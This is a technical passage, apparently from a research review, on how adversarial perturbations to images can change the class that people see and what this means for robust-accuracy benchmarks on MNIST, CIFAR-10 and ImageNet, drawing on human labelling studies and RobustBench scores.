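Changes of object are clearer in larger photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was barely visible and left the goldfinch intact. In another photograph, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 22. They did not run a labelling study on these images, but such replacements leave little doubt about the label.

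They expect the same problem in any dataset that contains small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change. For example, a patch of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 colour values. Shifting each value by 0.37 of the brightness range changes the image by about 19 in L2, even though the patch fills less than 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

### Making people see another animal

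Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, estimated that people can still recognise objects in 224 by 224 pixel photographs with random noise of L2 norm up to 30. They then looked for changes of the same size that would make people see a different animal.

The experiments used ImageNet photographs from nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The photographs were changed by projected gradient descent against four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In one experiment, the attack moved each photograph away from its own class, and in another, towards each of the eight other classes in turn.

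Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 observers online. The observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then pressed one of nine buttons. The experiment also included pictures of circles and triangles that any attentive person would get right, to correct for careless answers.

Changes computed from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at an L2 size of 30. When changes of that size were computed from the network trained at a budget of 3, people did not choose the original class in about 90% of answers. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The network trained at a budget of 1 was much less effective, and the one trained at 10 was slightly less effective than the one trained at 3.

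The 60% figure is the better evidence that images changed class. If a change had only made a photograph unreadable, people would have guessed, and their guesses would have matched the intended class about one time in nine. The figure is also an average over all eight possible target classes. The label-changing distance depends only on the nearest other class, so the share of photographs that could become at least one other animal with a change of this size is probably higher than 60%.

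Blending each photograph with another from the target class had no measurable effect at the same perturbation sizes. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2, so a change of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between them, and the blend is still mostly the original. The attack worked because it used the same budget to change the features that distinguish one animal from another.

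The effect also occurred with starting images from outside ImageNet. People chose the intended class 51% of the time when these images were photographs of the same nine kinds of animal, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

These results come from a viewing time of a fifth of a second, but Gaziv and colleagues found little difference when they repeated the disruption experiment with times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Even 800 milliseconds is brief, and some of the altered photographs might keep their original label if people could look for long enough to see what remains of the original animal. Some images also had only two observers, so the percentages are better evidence of the average effect than of the label of any single photograph.

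### Why attacks on robust networks draw other classes

A network that resists small changes is the better guide to changing what people see because of its gradient, which measures how strongly its loss responds to each pixel. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed these gradients as pictures. They looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers call the gradients of such adversarially trained networks perceptually aligned.

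The same paper shows how this can happen with a two-class problem, which Tramèr and colleagues adapted for their model of overly robust features. One strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. If there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a variance of 1 and an average of only 0.03 in the direction of the label, the weak features together identify the label 99.9% of the time.

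An ordinary classifier therefore spreads its weight across the weak features. For a linear classifier, the gradient is proportional to the weights, so it has a small component in each of 10,000 directions. An attacker who follows the gradient can reverse the averages of the weak features with shifts of 0.06, without changing the strong feature, which represents what a person would see.

Adversarial training penalises a classifier for relying on features that the attacker can cancel. At a budget of 0.06 or more, the only useful feature left is the strong one. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate, with or without an L∞ attack smaller than 1. Its gradient points entirely along the strong feature, so an attacker can change its answer only by changing what a person would see.

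Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust image networks at budgets much larger than those used in training. The attacked images often looked like members of another class, whereas attacks of the same size on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original. They also blended each photograph with its attacked version in steps, and the blended images changed smoothly from one class to the other. They called these experiments exploratory and showed example images without asking people to label them, so Gaziv and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence.

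On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues put the size of these interpolating changes at about 32/255 in L∞. They point out that some researchers had tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to resist every change of that size, and suggest that such networks may already be too invariant. They also mention an ImageNet photograph of a cat that came to look like a shower curtain print after a change of 16/255, where cat and shower curtain are both valid ImageNet classes.

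Robust networks could also help create invariance adversarial examples from photographs. The digit attack of Tramèr and colleagues relies on finding a similar image in pixel space, which rarely works for photographs. Researchers could instead use a network trained at a small budget to generate the change, then test a different network trained at a large budget on the resulting image. People would still have to confirm that the label had changed.

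Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks resemble human vision because adversarial training teaches them to ignore changes that people also ignore. This argument holds only while the perturbation budget used in training is too small to change an image's correct label.

### The sizes on one scale

L2 sizes depend on the number of values in an image, so they are hard to compare across datasets or with L∞ budgets. The conversion is simple. If an image has n values and r is the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change per value), then

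L2 size = r × √n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. An L2 size of 30 is therefore an average change of 30/388, or about 20/255 of the brightness range. Under an L∞ budget of ε, no value can change by more than ε, so the L2 size is at most ε × √n. For the ImageNet benchmark budget of 4/255, the maximum L2 size is about 6.1.

| Images | Change | L2 size | Average per value | What it marks |
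|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L∞ of 4/255 | up to 6.1 | up to 4/255 | benchmark budget |
| ImageNet | attack on robust network | 9 | 6/255 | 10% of answers name the intended class |
| ImageNet | attack on robust network | 30 | 20/255 | 60% of answers name the intended class |
| ImageNet | one photograph to another | 130 | 85/255 | typical distance |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 8/255 | up to 1.7 | up to 8/255 | benchmark budget |
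| CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 0.1 | up to 5.5 | up to 25/255 | 36% of answers keep the original label |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 of 6 | 6 | 28/255 | 57% of answers keep the original label |

Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest results with changes about five times larger than the ImageNet benchmark allows. Even at an L2 size of 9, still above the benchmark's limit, only about one answer in ten named the intended class. This suggests that the benchmark's limit of 4/255 preserves the label of most ImageNet photographs, although researchers seem to have chosen it because training still worked at that size.

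The margin is too small for much larger budgets. An L∞ budget of 16/255, which researchers once used for targeted attacks on ImageNet, allows changes with an L2 size of up to 24.3, and 20/255 allows slightly more than 30. A network that resisted every change of that size would probably have to keep the same label after many changes that make people see a different animal.

The exact threshold in L∞ is unknown because Gaziv and colleagues measured human responses only to L2 changes. They also made L∞ versions and judged by eye that the effects were comparable. Their L2 changes may alter some pixels by far more than the average of 20/255 and therefore not fit in an L∞ ball of that size. An L2 budget of 6.1 lets an attacker shift every value in a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 0.35, which is enough to cover a tiny object but far exceeds an L∞ budget of 4/255.

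CIFAR-10 seems to have a smaller margin. Its benchmark budget is twice as large per value, and its photographs are so small that people mislabel some of them even without an attack. The changes that reduced human accuracy to 36% were only about three times the benchmark budget. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label even at the benchmark budget.

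### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

An attack that works on both a network and a person shows that both respond to some of the same features, but their boundaries between classes may still differ. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes typically had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as a robust network.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images that would expose such disagreements. They chose four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training at 4/255 and compared them in pairs. For each pair, they searched for images that one network confidently assigned to class A and the other to class B, such as a lion and a race car. The search minimised

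−log P₁(A | x) − log P₂(B | x)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. This quantity is low only if both networks are confident in their different answers. Earlier searches of this kind had adjusted pixels directly and often produced patterns that people could not recognise. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the inputs of an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that the results would contain object-like shapes.

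Sixty people judged 1,008 images made from eight classes, with ten people judging each image. For each image, they chose between two classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The majority answer of the other people who saw an image predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four networks predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance level. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

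The chance-level result sounds worse than it is. The two networks always gave opposite answers and each person had to pick one of them, so exactly one network matched the person every time. The four scores therefore had to average about 50%, however well the networks agreed with people on other images. The experiment does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that shared people's preferences would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

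Seventeen other robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard provide a fairer test because they played no part in making the images. Their agreement with individual people averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between two people. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The 14-point gap is substantial, but the experiment included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training narrowed or widened the gap.

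These errors are consistent with the networks' robustness scores. Adversarial training at 4/255 constrains a network's predictions only very close to the training photographs, and the generated images need not be near them. For the same reason, the generated images are not invariance adversarial examples.

The resemblance between robust networks and people also depends on which aspect of an image changes. Nanda and colleagues found that images a robust network represented alike usually looked alike to people. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image while roughly preserving a network's response to a class. Maximizing the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, maximizing it in the network's middle layers changed texture, and maximizing it in the deep layers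 changed pose.

Twenty-five people sorted these images into 12 classes and, overall, recognised the robust network's images more often than the ordinary network's. But the robust network's images became harder to recognise as the differences moved to deeper layers, while the ordinary network's became easier. Training against small pixel changes seems to make a network handle pixels more like people do, but not more abstract properties such as pose.

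In all these comparisons, a researcher can compute an attack directly against a network, but an attack on people has to be made using a network and then transfer to them. Transfer usually weakens an attack. The four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to make images agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images aimed at the other networks, well above their scores on images aimed at themselves. A person might have similar weaknesses that no one can find without direct access to that person's visual system.

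Human experiments give only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true label, as hand editing did for digits. A network that modelled human vision better might find smaller changes that work. Weaknesses peculiar to one observer matter less, because the true label depends on what people agree they see.

### Another label or no label

A change can stop people from seeing a dog without making them see anything else. Forced-choice experiments can hide this difference because participants have to pick a class. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the intended class 70% of the time, more often than with real photographs, but the images for some classes were often unconvincing. A faint hint of a turtle may be enough to make people press "turtle" when the only alternatives are eight other animals, but they might not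 call the image a turtle if they could decline to answer.

Borji gave his five volunteers that option in his study of large changes that leave a network's answer the same. The table shows how their answers varied with the minimum L2 size of the change to a CIFAR-10 photograph. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Minimum L2 size | Original class | "Cannot tell" | Another class |
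|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 9% |

People named another class most often at intermediate perturbation sizes, when a blurred object might still look like something else. At larger sizes, they mostly gave up. Each row for altered images includes only 12 to 23 answers. The 26% is five answers out of 19, and those five may not all have named the same class. Random noise of the same size reduced recognition by a similar amount.

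If the people who answered "cannot tell" had been forced to choose a class, they would have had to guess, and most of their guesses would have looked like changed labels. For this reason, the 36% accuracy that Sharif and colleagues measured at an L∞ size of 0.1 does not mean that 36% of the photographs kept their class and the rest moved to another. Images that people cannot label are not invariance adversarial examples, but the original label no longer fits them either.

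Networks assign classes to an enormous number of images of this kind. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of image space that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the region for "cat", they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 90%. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied.

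One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

where each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in others, d is 2. If nine-tenths of the variance lies in one of the two directions, d is only about 1.2.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. The region of images that an ordinary network assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060, so it extended in almost every possible direction. The actual photographs in a class had a dimension of about 10. Nearly all the images sampled from the networks' regions looked like noise to people. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions, but even the most robust networks had regions with an average dimension of about 250.

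A few images from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these included a horse, a dog and a deer, from regions with 140, 133 and 80 dimensions. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, and its regions had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until their regions are as low-dimensional as human concepts.

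The comparison with human concepts is too weak to support that conclusion. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, not everything that people would call a cat. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little random noise, and such noise can point in any direction, so the full set of recognisable cat images also extends in every direction. The participation ratio gives little weight to directions with small variance, but this set is still much larger than the dataset.

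The fixed threshold of 90% also favours robust networks. According to Salvatore and colleagues, such networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on test photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A robust network's region may therefore be smaller partly because the network rarely reaches 90% confidence on any image. The noise images still clearly show that networks give confident answers where people would give none, and adversarial training at the usual budgets reduces this problem but does not remove it.

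## What robust accuracy measures once some labels have changed

Robust accuracy scores a prediction against the image's original label, even if the perturbation has changed the class that people see. A classifier that always agrees with people therefore cannot score 100% once the budget is large enough to change the class of some test images. Its highest possible score depends on how many test images an attacker can change in this way.

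### A ceiling for correct classifiers

Let q be the share of test inputs that some change within the budget ε turns into another class. This is the share of inputs whose label-changing distance is at most ε. A classifier that always agrees with people fails the robustness test on each of them, so

robust accuracy of a classifier that always agrees with people ≤ 1 − q

Let R be another model's robust accuracy. If R is above 1 − q, that model must be keeping its answer on some inputs where it should change it.

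The MNIST results at an L∞ budget of 0.4 show how many. The certified classifier of Zhang and colleagues provably keeps the correct original label throughout the ball for 87% of test images, and hand editing turned 88% of digits into other digits. Out of every 100 images, then, at most 13 lack a guarantee. Even if all 13 are among the 88 that can change class, the other 75 changeable images still have the guarantee. For each of those 75, the ball contains a different digit to which the classifier gives the original label. In general,

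share of inputs with an invariance error ≥ R + q − 1

A classifier that agreed with people could score at most 12% in this test. The certified classifier scored 87%, so it is wrong about some altered version of at least three-quarters of the test digits.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the certified classifier agreed with the human labels on only six of the 50 hand-edited digits. People saw a new digit in 44 of the 50, so the classifier was wrong on at least 38 of those, which is 76% of all 50.

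### How firm the digit figures are

The 87% is reliable because the proof covers the whole MNIST test set. The 88% comes from 50 randomly chosen digits, so the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 76% to 94%. The minimum share of invariance errors is therefore somewhere between 63% and 81%.

A stricter rule than 70% agreement among labellers would lower q, and a more skilful editor would raise it.

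The same calculation works for other MNIST classifiers. The values of q in the table come from hand editing and are 26% at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

| Classifier | Test budget | Robust accuracy R | Basis of R | Ceiling 1 − q | Minimum invariance errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at 0.4 | 0.4 | 87% | proof | 12% | 75% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.4 | 0.4 | 90% | attack | 12% | 78% |
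| Binary-ABS | 0.4 | 60% | attack | 12% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0.4 | 7% | attack | 12% | none |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0.3 | 92% | attack | 74% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 0.3 | 77% | attack | 74% | 3% |

Even at 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, a score of 92% is too high for a classifier that agrees with people. The margin is less certain than at 0.4, because 13 changed digits out of 50 are compatible with a q between 16% and 40%. The 3% for Binary-ABS could easily be zero.

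Only the certified classifier's minimum is based on a proven R. The others are based on attack scores, which are upper bounds on R, so a stronger attack could lower them.

A model that scores below the ceiling can still misclassify many inputs whose labels have changed. For the network trained at 0.3 and tested at 0.4, the formula gives a negative number, so it does not guarantee any errors. Yet this network gave the new label to only 16% of the digits that the automated attack had changed.

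### A predicted plateau on CIFAR-10

No one has measured q for photographs by editing them by hand. The closest evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had stalled just above 70% while ordinary accuracy was close to 100%.

They began by asking whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. After more than 200 training runs, they fitted a formula for a network's loss under attack:

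L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images, most of them made by image generators. For generated images as good as real ones, the fitted constants were A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. For a network the size of the best one tested, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, the first two terms are only about 0.06 and 0.10.

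Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With L = 0.48, the predicted plateau is 89.8%. Reaching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind available in 2024.

The plateau is an extrapolation, since the 73.71% robust accuracy of the paper's best network corresponds to a loss of about 0.69 on the fitted line, well above 0.48. A second formula, fitted to the same kind of data, puts the irreducible loss at 0.52, or 86.8% robust accuracy on that line. For images from one of the paper's best generators, the irreducible loss was about 0.56, or 83.8%. The formula also doesn't show why the remaining loss exists, which could be because of changed labels or a limitation of the training method or the type of network.

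### Where the human figure of 90.46% comes from

To find out whether changed labels were responsible, Bartoldson and colleagues examined their best network's failures. Under AutoAttack, the network classified 7,371 of 10,000 test images correctly and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and rating their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, did the same.

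The three people were right about an average of 1,675 images, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, which gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

GPT-4 was right about 1,160 of the images, and the same assumption gives it a score of 85.31%.

The human accuracy of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the match as support for both figures. The match is suggestive but weak, because the plateau depends on which formula one extrapolates and the human figure depends on which network one attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues also caution that people would not score 90.46% if someone attacked them directly. AutoAttack searched for changes that fooled the network, and people saw only those. An attacker who searched for changes that fool people would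 probably find more.

### Sorting the network's failures

Bartoldson and colleagues then separated valid images, in which people could still recognise the original class, from invalid ones. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

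They called 39% of the invalid images deceptive, because a majority of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. One attacked image of a horse, for example, looked like a dog. Most of the others were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

| Attacked images that the network got wrong | Number | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Invalid, deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |
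| Invalid, other | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Total | 2,629 | 26.3% |

The network was wrong about the 1,902 valid images, so changed labels don't explain 72% of its failures. On the 284 deceptive images, most of the people agreed with the network, so its new answers were arguably correct, but the benchmark counted them as failures. Counting all 284 as successes would raise the robust accuracy from 73.71% to at most 76.6%, because the network might still be wrong about other images in the same balls.

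Only the deceptive images are evidence about q, because an image adds to q if people see a different class in it. People see no class in an ambiguous image, so a classifier that agrees with them wherever they do see one may give any answer, including the original label. Ambiguous images therefore do not lower the ceiling for such a classifier, although they lower the scores of people who have to choose a class.

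If q is about 2.8%, the ceiling on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 97%, higher than the 90% one might infer from the human score. The best network scores far below both figures. R + q − 1 is about −23%, so its score doesn't imply any invariance errors.

The 2.8% figure may be too high because a majority required only two out of three people, less than the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required, and because people had to pick a class. It may instead be too low because AutoAttack is designed to change the network's answer, and an attack designed to change what people see might succeed on many more photographs.

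### Images that were unclear from the start

Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the human error of about 10% to invalid images, but their figures imply that these images account for only about two thirds of it. When they removed the 727 invalid images, the average human score rose to 96.46%. This implies that people correctly classified 1,574 of the 1,902 valid images and 101 of the 727 invalid ones. Of the 954 human errors, about 626 were on invalid images and 328 on valid ones.

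People would have made some of these errors without an attack. They labelled each original photograph after its attacked version, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. They therefore mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 originals, depending on whether the 25% is a relative difference or one in percentage points. Many of the photographs that a network gets wrong are hard for people too. The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 photographs before the attack.

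A photograph that people cannot recognise even before the attack inflates the count of invalid images, because the validity rule depends only on the attacked version. It would also distort an estimate of q. If people already see a deer in a photograph labelled "horse", their answer of "deer" after the attack does not show that the attack changed anything. A study of q should keep only the photographs that people label correctly before the attack. Unrecognisable originals are probably not a serious problem for the deceptive examples that Bartoldson and colleagues display, since they report that the original classes were much clearer in the unaltered versions.

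### What one network's failures can reveal

All 2,629 images came from attacks on a single network. Gaziv and colleagues found that changes computed from ordinary networks hardly affect people, so an audit of a much less robust network at the same budget would probably find a smaller proportion of invalid images. The 727 invalid images are therefore evidence of what can happen within 8/255, not a fixed list of bad images in CIFAR-10.

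This matters for the remedy that Bartoldson and colleagues propose, which is to leave out of the benchmark the test images that AutoAttack can make invalid. Without them, their network's score becomes

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

All 727 excluded images come from the network's failures, because no one checked whether its 7,371 successes were still valid. If 5% of those were also invalid, removing them would make the score 78.6%. Another network tested on the same 9,273 images would not have the same advantage, because the excluded images were all chosen from this network's failures.

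Removing the images also barely changes the gap between people and the network, which goes from 16.8 to 17.0 points. The human score rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, about as much as the network's.

The audit also could not have found invariance errors, because Bartoldson and colleagues showed people only images for which the network no longer predicted the original label. In their data, such errors could appear only among the 7,371 images that they assumed people would classify correctly.

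### A house that became a road

A dispute about a defence led to a smaller observation at 8/255. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that combines predictions from many network layers and several image resolutions. Jie Zhang and three co-authors, including Tramèr, then reported an attack that reduced its robust accuracy almost to zero.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced that result to a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's output, instead of from the original image. The total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could grow to 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust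 accuracy of more than 20% for a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100.

Fort also looked at correctly bounded attacks that did fool the defence and found that they often changed what people saw. In one image a house had become a road, and in another the sea had become a mountain. Fort showed both images to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, in November 2024 and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most chose the same wrong class as the model.

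Two hand-picked images cannot show how common the effect is, and a short list of classes makes agreement more likely. But the observation supports the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues with a different defence, dataset and group of observers. The programming error also matters when interpreting scores, because a near-zero score that seems to be for a budget of 8/255 may be for a much larger one.

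### Current scores

The network that Bartoldson and colleagues audited still ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. Its closest competitor, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the extra step. *VanillaBench*, which uses only AutoAttack figures, lists MeanSparse as the most robust model. It also notes that in July 2026 the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

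| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy on RobustBench | Same model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% |

Both scores marked "AutoAttack only" are from MeanSparse. Adapted attacks lowered its scores on other tests by two to three points, so these two may also be slightly too high. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports an L∞ score of 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. This is higher than the L∞ score of any RobustBench entry.

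These scores are all well below the ceiling that the known label changes imply, so at the benchmark budgets, a higher score still mostly means fewer real mistakes. That could change as networks improve. Deceptive images make up 11% of the best CIFAR-10 network's failures. If a future network reached 90% robust accuracy and still failed on 284 such images, they would make up 28% of its failures. The proportion could be even higher, because attacks on more robust networks tend to change what people see.

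### Reading a score at a larger budget

Researchers often test a network at budgets above the one they trained it with. Its robust accuracy nearly always falls, and the fall by itself does not reveal whether the network is making mistakes. That depends on what people see in the attacked images:

| What people see | Model's answer | Effect on robust accuracy | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| original class | another class | failure | sensitivity error |
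| new class | the new class | failure | correct |
| new class | the original class | none | invariance error |
| new class | a third class | failure | error |
| no class | any class | failure if the answer changes | no right answer |

If robust accuracy falls while people still see the original class, the model is failing. This is the likely explanation at budgets only slightly above the usual ones. On ImageNet, Gaziv and colleagues had to change photographs by an average of about 20/255 per colour value before most of people's answers named another animal. If a network trained at 4/255 loses most of its accuracy at 8/255, it is probably making ordinary mistakes.

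A fall in robust accuracy is correct behaviour when the model predicts the class that people now see. A low score does not show this, even if it matches the highest score a correct classifier could reach. The MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.3 scored 7% at a budget of 0.4, close to the maximum of 12%, but it rarely predicted the new digits.

A model whose robust accuracy exceeds 1 − q must make some invariance errors. Each point above that level adds a point to the minimum share of inputs with such errors, so comparing two models by robust accuracy can favour the worse one. For example, if q is 88%, a model that scores 90% must make invariance errors on at least 78% of inputs, and one that scores 80% on at least 68%. On CIFAR-10, a high score at 32/255 would be suspect even without a measured q, because Addepalli and colleagues judged that attacks of that size change many labels.

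Testing at several budgets helps to show where a score stops being meaningful. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting a robustness–perturbation curve, which shows the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly as the budget grows. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) similarly tests budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A second curve for 1 − q would show the highest score a correct classifier could reach at each budget. For MNIST, hand-edited images give a limit of about 74% at a budget of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. Wherever a model's curve is above this limit, the model must be making invariance errors.

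When the model's curve lies below the ceiling, a similar calculation shows that label changes cannot explain the failures on at least 1 − R − q of the inputs, because no image of another class lies in their balls. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the audit's estimate of q, that is about 23% of the test set.

This second calculation is less reliable because it requires the true value of q. Human studies can find label changes but cannot rule out others, so the true q may be higher than the estimate and the share of unexplained failures lower. An underestimate of q leaves R + q − 1 valid as a guarantee, though a weaker one. The remaining failures may also include ambiguous images, so people still need to inspect them.

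### The human labels a fair reading needs

Having people label two sets of images would answer most questions about a score at a large budget. The first set contains attacked images that changed the model's answer, as in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Their labels separate the model's real mistakes from its correct responses. The second set contains images that someone has altered within the budget to change what people see, without using the model under test, as Tramèr and colleagues did for digits. Their labels give an estimate of q, and running the model on these images measures its invariance errors directly.

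Labellers should be able to answer that an image shows none of the classes, since a forced guess can look like a changed label. They should also label the unaltered images, ideally with different people judging the two versions of each image so that memory of one doesn't affect the label given to the other.

The number of labellers and the agreement rule also affect how many images count as changed. Suppose people are evenly split on whether an image shows the old class or a new one. With three labellers and a majority rule, the image counts as changed half the time, compared with about 17% of the time with ten labellers and a 70% rule. Using more images makes q more precise. At a q of 88%, increasing the sample from 50 images to about 160 would reduce the margin of error from roughly nine points to five.

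Recent human studies have developed parts of such a procedure, but none seems to have repeated the audit of Bartoldson and colleagues on images attacked within a benchmark's budget. Reznik and colleagues included five easy images to catch inattentive participants, repeated 30 images to test consistency, and excluded four of 64 participants. However, their generated images did not come from the norm balls around test photographs.

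Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a protocol for attacks that no norm limits, such as changing an object's colours. They require that people's most common label stay the same, which they write as

arg max P(y | x) = arg max P(y | x′)

where P(y | x) is the share of people who give image x the label y. Their protocol calculates in advance how many participants a study needs, and it screens them for colour blindness and for whether they understand the task. In a study with 346 participants, people could tell that images from all six attacks they tested had been modified.

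Their main measurement was whether people noticed a modification, not whether they saw a different class. Someone may notice strange colours in a photograph of a dog and still call it a dog. Research on q requires the label people assign, and an image can count towards q even if it looks completely natural.

Language models that can interpret images would make labelling cheaper, but the evidence so far does not support relying on them alone. In the CIFAR-10 audit, GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images, compared with 64% for people. An audit that used GPT-4 alone would have classified many recognisable images as invalid and excused real mistakes by the network. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, consistently flagged modified images for four of the six attacks, and they suggest using it as a first screen. Both models are now old, and a newer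 one might come closer to human labels, but researchers would have to check it against people on the same attacked images.

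## Training for robustness at larger budgets

Addepalli and colleagues use a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog to illustrate the problem with training at larger budgets. An attack of 16/255 makes the frog look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still requires the network to answer "frog". This conflicts with the network's need to recognise real deer.

The comparison covered four training methods on CIFAR-10, each at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. PGD-AT is ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for an image and its attacked version differ. AWP uses the TRADES loss but also shifts the network's weights in a direction that increases the loss before each update, so that the network learns to tolerate such shifts. FAT stops each attack soon after the network starts to misclassify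 the image, and lets attacks run longer as training proceeds.

In the table, GAMA is a strong attack that uses the network's gradients, and Square uses random search. All figures are percentages of test images that the network gave their original label.

| Method | Training budget | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
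| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 | 25.07 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |

Training at 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 points for TRADES and 16 points for PGD-AT. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting labels. PGD-AT and FAT gained robust accuracy at 16/255, but TRADES and AWP lost some. Conflicting labels don't fully explain that loss, because the test at 16/255 also counts "frog" as the correct answer for a frog altered to look like a deer. Some of the damage probably occurs because training at large budgets is difficult in itself.

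### Conflicting labels as noise

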